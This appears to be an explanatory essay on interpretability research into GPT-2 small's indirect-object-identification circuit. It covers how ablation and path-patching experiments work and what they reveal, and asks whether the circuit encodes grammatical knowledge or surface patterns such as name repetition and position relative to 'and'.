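# Grammar or surface pattern: what the indirect-object circuit shows about a language model's linguistic knowledge

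## The task, its grammar and the rival explanations

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models work inside. A model receives the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the next word. Most readers would say "Mary". John is the giver, and if he were also the recipient, an English speaker would write "himself" instead of repeating his name. The grammar also allows "the cashier" or "a stranger", but "Mary" is the most likely answer because she is the only other person the sentence has mentioned.

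The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), which traced the completion in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, to 26 of the model's internal components. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for such mechanisms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) count the task among the most studied in the field. GPT-2 small may have identified the indirect object, as the task's name suggests, but a much simpler procedure, such as picking the name that was not repeated, also produces "Mary". The correct completion therefore can't settle whether the mechanism found in 2022 reflects knowledge of grammar or a shortcut that happens to agree with grammar on sentences like this one.

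### Subjects, recipients and indirect objects

The subject of an English statement is the phrase that normally comes before the verb and agrees with it, like "John" in "John gave a drink to Mary". The full example has two clauses, and the subject of the first, whose verb is "went", is "Mary and John". IOI researchers use "the subject" to mean the subject of the last clause.

Argument structure is the set of participants that a verb calls for, together with how a sentence expresses each of them. "Sleep" calls for one participant and "give" for three. The University of Colorado's *Predicate* entry for "give", part of a lexicon of verbs and their participants, lists the three as a giver, a thing given and an entity given to (the recipient). English can arrange them in two ways: "John gave a drink to Mary" and "John gave Mary a drink". The word order differs and only the first sentence has a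 preposition, but Mary ends up with the drink in both. The University of Rochester's *give-13.1*, a lexicon entry for verbs of the "give" class, formalizes this with a single analysis for "They lent a bicycle to me" and "They lent me a bicycle": the agent possesses the thing at the start, the recipient possesses it at the end, and the agent causes the change.

Grammarians disagree about whether Mary is the *indirect object* in both sentences. Mary is traditionally called the indirect object in "John gave Mary a drink", but many grammars call "to Mary" a prepositional phrase. Linguistics Girl's *Lies Your Grammar Teacher Told You*, a blog post on school grammar, states that an indirect object stops being one when it moves behind "to". The University of Pennsylvania's *Ditransitive constructions and dative shift*, part of a formal grammar of English, uses the term for both positions, but also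 for the refrigerator in "Christy put a cannoli in the refrigerator", which is not a recipient. Linguists who compare languages use the term differently. In WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures, the "indirect-object construction" is the one with "to", because the preposition distinguishes the recipient from an ordinary object, and "gave Mary a drink" is a "double-object construction". A questionnaire from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology makes the same distinction. *Revisiting the evidence for objects in English* disputes that the indirect object is a central category of English grammar.

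The distinction matters because the task uses only one of the two arrangements. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and in every template the missing name comes right after "to". Thirteen of the templates use "give". The other two use "said to", where Mary is spoken to rather than given something. On a common usage of the term, then, the model never has to find an indirect object. "Recipient" is the safer word, since it names Mary's role in the event regardless of where her name stands. It also sets a higher standard, because a model that had learnt the argument structure of "give" should treat Mary as the recipient in both arrangements, and success with "to" doesn't show whether the model can do this in the other one.

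### From the prompt to a score

A language model of this kind takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in the IOI sentences every name is a single token. The model first computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, its probability is

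$$p(w)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Wang and colleagues use a compact notation for the parts of the sentence. IO is the name that completes it correctly, here Mary. S is the repeated giver's name, here John, with S1 for its first occurrence and S2 for its second. END is the last token before the prediction, here "to". (The labels already contain a grammatical interpretation. "Unrepeated name" and "repeated name" would fit the same tokens equally well.)

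Their main measure is the logit difference, $z_{IO}-z_S$, which is positive when "Mary" scores higher than "John". The denominators cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of $\Delta$ means that the correct name is $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and it scored IO above S in 99.3% of cases. But the average probability of IO was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words, mostly words the measure doesn't include.

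The logit difference subtracts one name's score from the other's, so anything that raises the scores of all names equally cancels out. GPT-2 small may well have learnt that a person is likely to come after "gave a drink to", which would be a piece of argument structure, but this would raise the scores of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged. The measure therefore shows which name scores higher, but not why a name belongs in that position.

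Scoring each model on its single most likely continuation changes which models do well. Mueller and colleagues report 92% for GPT-2 small on this measure and 69% for the much larger Llama-3.1 8B. This scoring presumably counts a sensible continuation such as "the cashier" as an error, so the lower score isn't good evidence that the larger model understands giving and receiving less well.

### Heads, ablation and patching

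Nautilus' *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* explains that the simplest language model only memorises which word tends to follow which. At "to", such a model would have no access to Mary or John. GPT-2 is a transformer, in which attention heads carry information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds transformed information from the highly weighted positions to the current one. One head, or a chain of heads, has to bring information about the two names to END. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. They support the claim by intervening on the components.

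One intervention is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model loses. The obvious method is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on that output having roughly its usual size, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes whatever differs between the reference sentences and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes. Ordinary IOI sentences always repeat a name, so an average over them would still have carried the information that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no name repeats.

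They also computed each average within a single template to keep grammatical information constant. This is reasonable for studying how the model tells two names apart, but it limits what the experiment can show about grammar. Suppose a component registers, in every sentence of a template, that the token before "gave" is the subject of the last clause. Ablating the component replaces its output with an average that still contains this information, so the experiment would show no loss even if the component were essential. This method finds a circuit for whatever varies between the two sets of sentences, which is mainly the names and their repetition.

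Activation patching, a close relative of ablation, replaces a component's activity on one sentence with its activity on another and measures how the output changes. *Detection Without Suppression* gives an example that also bears on how natural the answer "Mary" is. It follows models through training and finds that accuracy on IOI first drops below chance, meaning that the models favour "John", and then recovers. During the dip, patching in activity from a version in which the name at S2 was not a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94. After the recovery, the same patch lowered it by 4.13. Repetition thus first pushed the prediction towards the repeated name and later away from it. Detecting that "John" has occurred before is separate from avoiding it, and any account of the finished model has to explain the avoidance.

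The comparison sentence also matters in patching because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, it largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random one, the experiment concerns the choice between the correct name and a random name, which is not the same as producing the correct name. Similarly, comparing two sentences that differ only in their names can show how a model tracks names. To learn whether a component responds to who is the subject or who receives something, the experimenter has to change those roles and hold the rest fixed.

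### Five rules, one answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes the task in two ways that aren't equivalent. The introduction says that the model should predict "the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". A few pages later, the paper gives the procedure it says the circuit implements: list the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. That procedure doesn't mention subjects or clauses. Later papers add other descriptions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as predicting the recipient of an action. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which studies much smaller models, describes it as both "coreference-like reasoning" (coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person) and "exclusionary logic". All of these descriptions fit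 the correct answer, but they are competing explanations of how a model computes it.

Five candidate rules cover most of the ground.

| Rule | Procedure | Applied to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-name rule | Output the name that occurs only once | John occurs twice and Mary once, so "Mary" |
| Latest-name rule | Output a name other than the one mentioned most recently | The last name before the gap is John, so "Mary" |
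| Position rule | Find where the repeated name stood in the opening pair of names and output the other member | John stood second in "Mary and John", so the first name, "Mary" |
| Subject rule | Exclude the grammatical subject of the final clause and output another participant | John is the subject of "gave", so "Mary" |
| Recipient rule | Use the verb and its construction to work out who receives the object | "Give" puts its recipient after "to"; John is the giver and the drink is the gift, so "Mary" |

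The five rules agree on all 15 templates, not just on this sentence. Wang and colleagues used each template with the opening names in either order, to guard against a model that always produced the first name. Such a model would be wrong about half the time, but all five rules still give the right answer. In both orders, the repeated name is also the latest name, the subject of the last clause and the person who gives or speaks. (For "said to", the recipient rule has to be stretched slightly to treat the person addressed as the recipient.) The score of 99.3% therefore supports all five rules equally.

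The model's errors don't help distinguish between the rules either. Each rule, followed strictly, would get all of these sentences right. GPT-2 small makes 640 errors on the 60,000 prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, about one in a hundred, so it doesn't strictly follow any of the rules.

The unique-name, latest-name and position rules are surface strategies. They require a way to recognise names, and then only counting, recency or order. They would give the same answer for the bare list "Mary, John, John". The subject rule requires syntax, because it depends on where the last clause begins and which phrase is its subject. It doesn't depend on what the verb means. If John "took a drink from" someone, the subject rule would still exclude John and produce "Mary", although Mary would be losing the drink, not receiving it. Only the recipient rule requires argument structure, because it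 depends on the fact that "give" expresses its giver as the subject and its recipient after "to", and that "take" works differently.

Even the recipient rule can't select a name from the verb alone. The verb indicates that a recipient comes next, but the rule still has to exclude the giver to reach "Mary". In practice all five rules arrive at "Mary" by ruling out John, and they differ in why: his name is repeated, his name is the most recent, he held a certain place in the opening pair, he is the subject, or he is the giver. Evidence that a model suppresses "John" is therefore consistent with all five. Deciding between them requires evidence about *which property of John* triggers the suppression. A model could also use several of these properties at once, with different weights, and the standard task would not reveal this.

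The two explanations imply different behavior on some sentences, for instance when Mary's name also appears twice before the gap. The unique-name rule then gives no answer, though the grammar of the last clause hasn't changed. A model that relies on that rule should do poorly there, while one that tracks the giver should perform as before. One reason Wang and colleagues give for studying mechanisms is that it helps predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who explained the circuit with the wrong rule would predict the model's behavior correctly on the 15 templates but incorrectly on the unfamiliar sentences where predictions would be useful.

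## How GPT-2 small completes the sentence

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe consists of 26 attention heads. In outline, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before, and heads at the final "to" use this information to make a last group of heads attend less to "John". That last group copies whichever name it attends to, so the output is "Mary". Subjects, verbs and recipients don't appear in this description. GPT-2 small may complete these sentences without using their grammar, or the experiments may have been unable to detect that it does use it. Judging this requires knowing how the researchers found the circuit.

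A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. If $x_j$ is that vector at position $j$, an attention head working at position $i$ computes a query $q_i$ from $x_i$ and a key $k_j$ from every position up to $i$. Leaving out scaling and normalization, its attention weights and its output are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}},\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

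A head "attends to" a token when the weight $a_{ij}$ on its position is high, and it "writes" by adding $h_i$ to the vector at position $i$. Training fixes the matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head writes for a given $x_j$. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's query, its keys, or its values, which are the content of $x_j$ that it passes on. Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, starting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

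### Tracing back from the output

An ordinary patching experiment replaces a head's activity and lets the change spread through the rest of the model. If the output changes, the head may have acted on it directly or through some later head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these cases apart. They pair an IOI sentence with a comparison sentence that has three random names in the same template, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They choose a sending head and a receiver, and run the model four times:

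1. They run the comparison sentence and save the activity of every head.
2. They run the IOI sentence and save the same.
3. They run the IOI sentence again, holding every head at its activity from run 2 except the sender, which gets its activity from run 1. They record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. They run the IOI sentence a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

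The change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures how much the connection from sender to receiver matters. Run 3 recomputes the MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process each position separately, so the connection can pass through them. It can't pass through another attention head.

The researchers first took the final scores as the receiver. Patching three heads at END (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others (10.7 and 11.10) greatly increased it. The researchers then took the queries of the first three heads as the receiver and found that four other heads at END (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affect them. The values of those four heads depend on four heads at S2, the second "John". Two of the S2 heads attend to the first "John", and two attend to the token after it. The keys of the latter two depend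 on 2.2 and 4.11. A separate search on the keys of the four heads at END found three weaker contributors.

"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't trace what feeds the keys of attention heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, on the grounds that "Mary" comes early in the sentence and its vector probably holds little information about the task. This is plausible, but it's an assumption.

### Following the prompt forwards

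The table lists the seven classes of attention heads involved in completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The backup heads come last because they matter mainly when other heads are missing.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", the token after S1 | The first "John" (S1) | A record that "John" came just before |
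| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" (S2) | The first "John" | That the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | "went" | Much the same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" (END) | The second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for the name they attend to |
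| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Mostly "Mary", with exceptions | Mostly a higher score for "Mary", once the name movers are gone |

The previous-token heads mark "went" as the word that followed "John". They do this for any token. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other head in the model did.

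Two routes then lead from the second "John" (S2) back to the first (S1). The duplicate-token heads take the direct one, and the induction heads go through "went". Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A B and then A again, they attend from the second A to B and raise the score of B. They can do this because of the mark that a previous-token head left on B. In ordinary text, an induction head would therefore make the model more likely to write "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, later heads instead use its output as a pointer to S1, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The word "went" matters here only because it comes right after S1. When the opening names are in the other order, "John and Mary", the token after S1 is "and", and the induction heads attend to that.

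The researchers also tested the heads at S2 on random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Random tokens have no subjects or verbs, so these four heads can detect repetition without grammar. Head 0.10 didn't stand out in this test. On web text, it attended to the earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name, which suggests it is somewhat sensitive to the kind of word, though not to its grammatical role.

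At END, the S-inhibition heads place about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on S2, so they collect what earlier heads wrote there. Their output signals which name was repeated and, more strongly, where that name first appeared. Both signals change the queries of the name movers. When the researchers replaced the activity of all four S-inhibition heads at once with activity from the comparison sentences, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

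In the intact model, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues fed them the vectors of many names and calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. A name mover will therefore copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so whether the answer is correct depends entirely on where the name movers attend. No class of heads in the circuit attends mainly to "gave" or to "a drink".

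Later work with other methods supports the general layout. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) isolated the small part of a model's activity that carries the choice between the names at S2 and at END, and removed it. In GPT-2 small, removing it at S2 alone reduced the separation of right from wrong answers to 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the five other models it examined, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, performance fell to about chance only when it was removed at both places. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer. They replaced the activity of a set of heads with activity from another prompt, and counted the set as sufficient if the model then reliably gave the other prompt's answer. The smallest sufficient set has three heads in GPT-2 small, but two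 in each of five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in the random seed of their training. The details of the circuit therefore depend partly on the training run, even though all six models are about 99% accurate.

### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that replace it

The negative name movers work like name movers, except that they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general function. If earlier layers predict a word that has occurred in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it reduces the chance of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, this accounts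 for 76.9% of the head's effect. In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary". Its behavior depends on what the model is about to output, and the explanation does not involve who receives the drink.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now did the copying. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and that didn't belong to another class. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one (11.2) favours "John", and the last (9.7) attends to the second "John".

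It is odd that the model compensates when its name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout as well. In GPT-2 small, they traced 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. Without the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes another part of the compensation to normalization, which rescales what remains when one contribution disappears, and describes the compensation as a whole as noisy.

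Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of an upstream signal, where 1 is its normal value and 0 removes the contrast between the two answers, and measure how much a later component contributes to the correct answer:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component always works against the signal, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit this line, all with a negative $\gamma$. On this view, nothing switches on when the name movers fail. A head with a negative $\gamma$ can look idle in the intact model because its opposition to the signal nearly cancels a positive contribution of its own.

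A small loss after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare this to an OR gate in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one has no effect. A route that used syntax could therefore be hard to find if it ran alongside the one that detects repetition.

### How much of the behavior the circuit explains

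Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. In these criteria, $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ is the average after mean ablation of every head outside the circuit $C$. $K$ is a set of heads that the experimenter removes from the circuit and, in the second criterion, also from the full model. A single head is written $v$.

| Criterion | Requirement | Formula |
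|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone performs about as well as the model | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | Circuit and model stay alike whatever heads one removes from both | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K\subseteq C$ |
| Minimality | Every head makes a difference in at least one setting | For every $v\in C$ there is a $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large |

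The circuit alone falls short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

The second criterion is needed because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contained two identical circuits and either one was enough, a researcher who had found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. Removing that circuit from the model would expose the mistake, since the model would still produce the answer. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every subset of the 26 heads, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies between circuit and model. A greedy search, which repeatedly drew a few heads at random and added the one that increased the discrepancy most, found sets with discrepancies of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, which matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence.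 These sets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The circuit is therefore missing something in GPT-2 small that helps with the task, and this test doesn't show what it does.

On minimality, every head passes, some of them narrowly. The weakest change the score by about 1% of the original logit difference.

The 87% faithfulness score is also less reliable than it looks. A cruder circuit about half the size, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better even though it explained less. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the evaluation with small changes in method. They cut individual connections instead of replacing whole heads, took replacement activity from single sentences instead of averages, or ablated at every position instead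 of selected ones. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' specification of the circuit gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the good average is partly the result of overshoots and shortfalls cancelling out.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, the laboratory that also produced the circuit, describes a stricter test. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some of the model's internal activity could be replaced with activity from a different input without affecting the behavior. Causal scrubbing makes all of those replacements at once and checks whether the behavior survives. One of the circuit's discoverers later applied it to the IOI hypothesis and got a lower figure. The logit difference was 1.85, about half of the original,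 when the MLP layers were left free to act on every path. It was 0.83, or 22%, under a narrower hypothesis that kept only the direct interactions between heads. In both cases, the spread between sentences was larger than the average. He concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best short descriptions available, but that many other paths also matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly. The team also suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

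The choice of task also limits the result. The researchers called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked IOI largely for being crisp and algorithmic, and so easier to interpret. That is a sensible way to begin, but a task chosen because a short algorithm solves it is likely to yield a short algorithm. The circuit is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-2 small handles givers and recipients in less tidy sentences.

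### What the comparison sentences keep constant

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, since that is true of both prompts.

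The IOI experiments compare the example sentence with one such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The names are different and none is repeated, but the last clause starts at the same point and has the same subject position, verb and construction with "to". If GPT-2 small followed the subject rule, it would need one component to identify the subject's position in the last clause and another to carry the name from that position to END. Path patching would find the second component, because its activity would change from "John" to "Susan". The first component's activity would be identical in the two sentences, so path patching would show no effect, however important the component was. The researchers would therefore find a circuit that moves names but lacks the part that makes it syntactic.

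If GPT-2 small uses grammar to complete the sentence, it could do so in the S-inhibition heads. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John", and Wang and colleagues say they don't understand these attention patterns. Repetition explains some of it, since heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. The researchers found no head with a significant effect on the queries. But a query for "the subject of this clause" would be the same in both sentences, so the experiment couldn't have detected it. In every template the second "John" is the repeated name, the latest name and the subject, and any of these properties could attract the heads' attention.

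Averaging within a template also affects the faithfulness score. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, they replaced the output of the other 118 heads with each head's average for that template. Those averages still carry grammatical information, so the circuit scored 87% with that information supplied. Wang and colleagues regarded the information as unrelated to the task, which assumes part of the answer to whether the task is grammatical.

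This kind of blind spot had already misled the team once. In an early version of the work, they took the averages from ordinary IOI sentences, and knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to make little difference. When they took the averages from sentences without a repeated name, the heads proved essential. Nobody has made the corresponding change for grammar in these experiments.

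Miller and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. The program uses those positions, but they are the same for every input. Replacing them with positions from another input therefore changes nothing, and that type of ablation leaves the connection out of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information and shows that the model needs it. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires choosing a type of ablation as well as a set of prompts. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. But zero ablation also disturbs much else, which is why Wang and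 colleagues had abandoned it.

The usual comparison sentences don't avoid the dilemma, though a better choice would. Heimersheim and Nanda list five ways of altering an IOI prompt, from replacing one name to replacing all of them, and say which property each one reveals. All five keep the verb and the construction. One makes Mary the giver, but it also makes "Mary" the repeated name and the most recent one.

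On these templates, GPT-2 small does depend on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues removed the three duplicate-token heads, the circuit's logit difference fell to 0.60, and without the four induction heads it fell to 0.97. Knocking out whole classes of heads in the full model gave similar results. John is still the subject of "gave" when those heads are off, so a model that relied on the subject rule alone should still have preferred "Mary" by a wide margin. The design leaves open whether syntax also contributes, for instance by directing the S-inhibition heads to the right "John".

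Grammatical knowledge could also contribute through the MLP layers. They can't move a name from one position to another, but they could mark a word as a subject or a verb. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers "John". Knocking out any one of the later layers has little effect, but knocking them all out together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues took the MLP layers as given in their circuit and left their role to future work.

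Wang and colleagues describe one head in the circuit in grammatical terms. In the main text they write that backup head 9.7 "seems to track and copy subjects of clauses", which here means copying the second "John", the wrong answer. In an appendix, however, they write that the head attends to S2 and "writes negatively", which would count against "John". The ablation figures fit the appendix better. With the name movers and several backup heads already gone, removing 9.7 as well lowers the circuit's logit difference from 0.95 to 0.81, so the head must have been helping "Mary". A head that located the subject of the final clause and lowered that name's score would be applying the subject rule, if only as a minor contributor. But Wang and colleagues didn't study the backup heads closely, and on their templates a head that attended to the latest name would also attend to the second "John".

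## What the circuit's signals and parts encode

The signal from the S-inhibition heads encodes the repeated name and, more strongly, the position where it first appeared. This matters for choosing among the five rules because only the position rule uses a name's position in the opening pair.

### A name to avoid and a place to avoid

Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of information the token signal and the position signal. Both signals point to the same "John" in an IOI sentence, so the researchers couldn't separate them by running the model on that sentence alone. Instead, they ran GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence, replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on a different "donor" sentence, and let the model recompute everything that follows. They chose donors that reverse one signal and keep the other.

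The table gives a donor of each kind for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The scores are averages over many sentences.

| Donor sentence | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went, John gave (no change) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom went, Tom gave | Tom (irrelevant) | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary went, Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
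| John and Mary went, John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| Alice and Tom went, Alice gave | Alice (irrelevant) | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John went, Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

The effects roughly add up. Let $s_{pos}$ be 1 if the donor keeps the original place and −1 if it reverses it. Let $s_{tok}$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Then

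$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,s_{pos}+0.99\,s_{tok}$$

with an average error of 7% of the original score. The place counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The fourth row is the most informative about grammar. In its donor, John is still the repeated name, the most recent name, the subject of "gave" and the giver. The only change is that he comes first in the opening pair. Yet the donor's signal makes the model prefer "John", because it steers the name movers away from the first place in the pair, which Mary holds in the original sentence. If the S-inhibition heads passed on only who the subject is, this donor would have made no difference.

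The experiment shows the form in which GPT-2 small passes on the exclusion of John, but not why the model excludes him. The model could first identify the subject of "gave" by its grammar, then look up where that name appeared earlier and pass on that position. All six rows would come out the same, because the repeated name is the subject in every donor. The results therefore don't establish that the model follows the position rule and ignores syntax.

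Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with the repeated name in the other place lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. The drop was less than 8% as large when they patched from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place. These heads therefore supply the repeated name's place and almost no information about which name it is. The name presumably comes from the vector at the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend there.

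How the model represents "place" remained open. Donors with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal doesn't encode absolute position in the text. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

### Before or after "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. The output of an attention layer in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and a single number rarely has one consistent meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

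$$z=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over after the sum. Training pushes most of the coefficients $f_i$ to zero, so only about 20 features are active ("fire") on a typical token in layer 5. Researchers read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common.

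Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time from the output of layer 5 at the second "John". That layer contains three of the circuit's induction heads. Hundreds of features fire at that position on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three respond to repeated tokens, and each seems to depend on the word "and". Two fire when the token's earlier occurrence came before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third fires when it came after, as in "Mary and John".

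A description based on reading examples can easily be wrong, so the researchers tested this one without the autoencoder. They replaced the output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from an altered prompt. The first alteration changed all the names and added filler at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the output to zero counts as 0%, so the signal can't be mainly the distance between the two occurrences. The second changed just "and" to "alongside" and preserved only 43%.

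That second result also shows that a simple count such as "the second name in the sentence" can't be the whole explanation, since the names kept their order. But Kissane and colleagues go further and propose that the position relative to "and" *solely* determines the signal, which their own figures don't quite support. If nothing else mattered, little should have remained once "and" was gone, yet other replacements preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). Some of what remains could well come from the order of the names.

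The replacements also change the grammar. In "Mary and John went to the store", the two names together form the subject. In "Mary alongside John went to the store", the subject is Mary, and "alongside John" modifies it. "Plus" joins two nouns much as "and" does, and it preserved the most. A related feature in layer 3 responds to "or" as well as "and". So GPT-2 small may register that two words are coordinated, which would be a modest piece of syntax, or it may register a handful of joining words, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

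Either way, the signal concerns the opening pair and has little to do with who does what in the last clause. In the "alongside" prompts, John is still the repeated name, the most recent name, the subject and the giver, yet more than half of the effect disappears. The features don't require a subject either. One of the texts on which the layer 3 feature fires most strongly contains "break up clots", where "clots" is the object of the verb. The position rule fits these results well if "where the repeated name stood" means "on which side of the joining word". The subject rule fails for this particular signal, which doesn't encode subjecthood, but the S-inhibition heads might still select the second "John" because he is the subject and then collect the place information stored there.

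Kissane and colleagues also found that an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small sometimes partly promotes the correct name, Mary, instead of only ruling John out. They followed the signal from layer 5 through this head (8.6) to one name mover (9.9) and measured how it changed attention to the second name in the pair. The signal lowers that attention when the pair is "Mary and John" and raises it when the pair is "John and Mary". Eight pairs of features account for 62% of the variation in these attention scores, so this is a good but incomplete description of one path.

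The same analysis partly traces the name movers' keys, which the original circuit study left untraced. On the path that Kissane and colleagues examined, the keys contain two features that fire on names following "and". The vector of an early name thus encodes whether the name comes first or second in the pair, and the mechanism uses this information.

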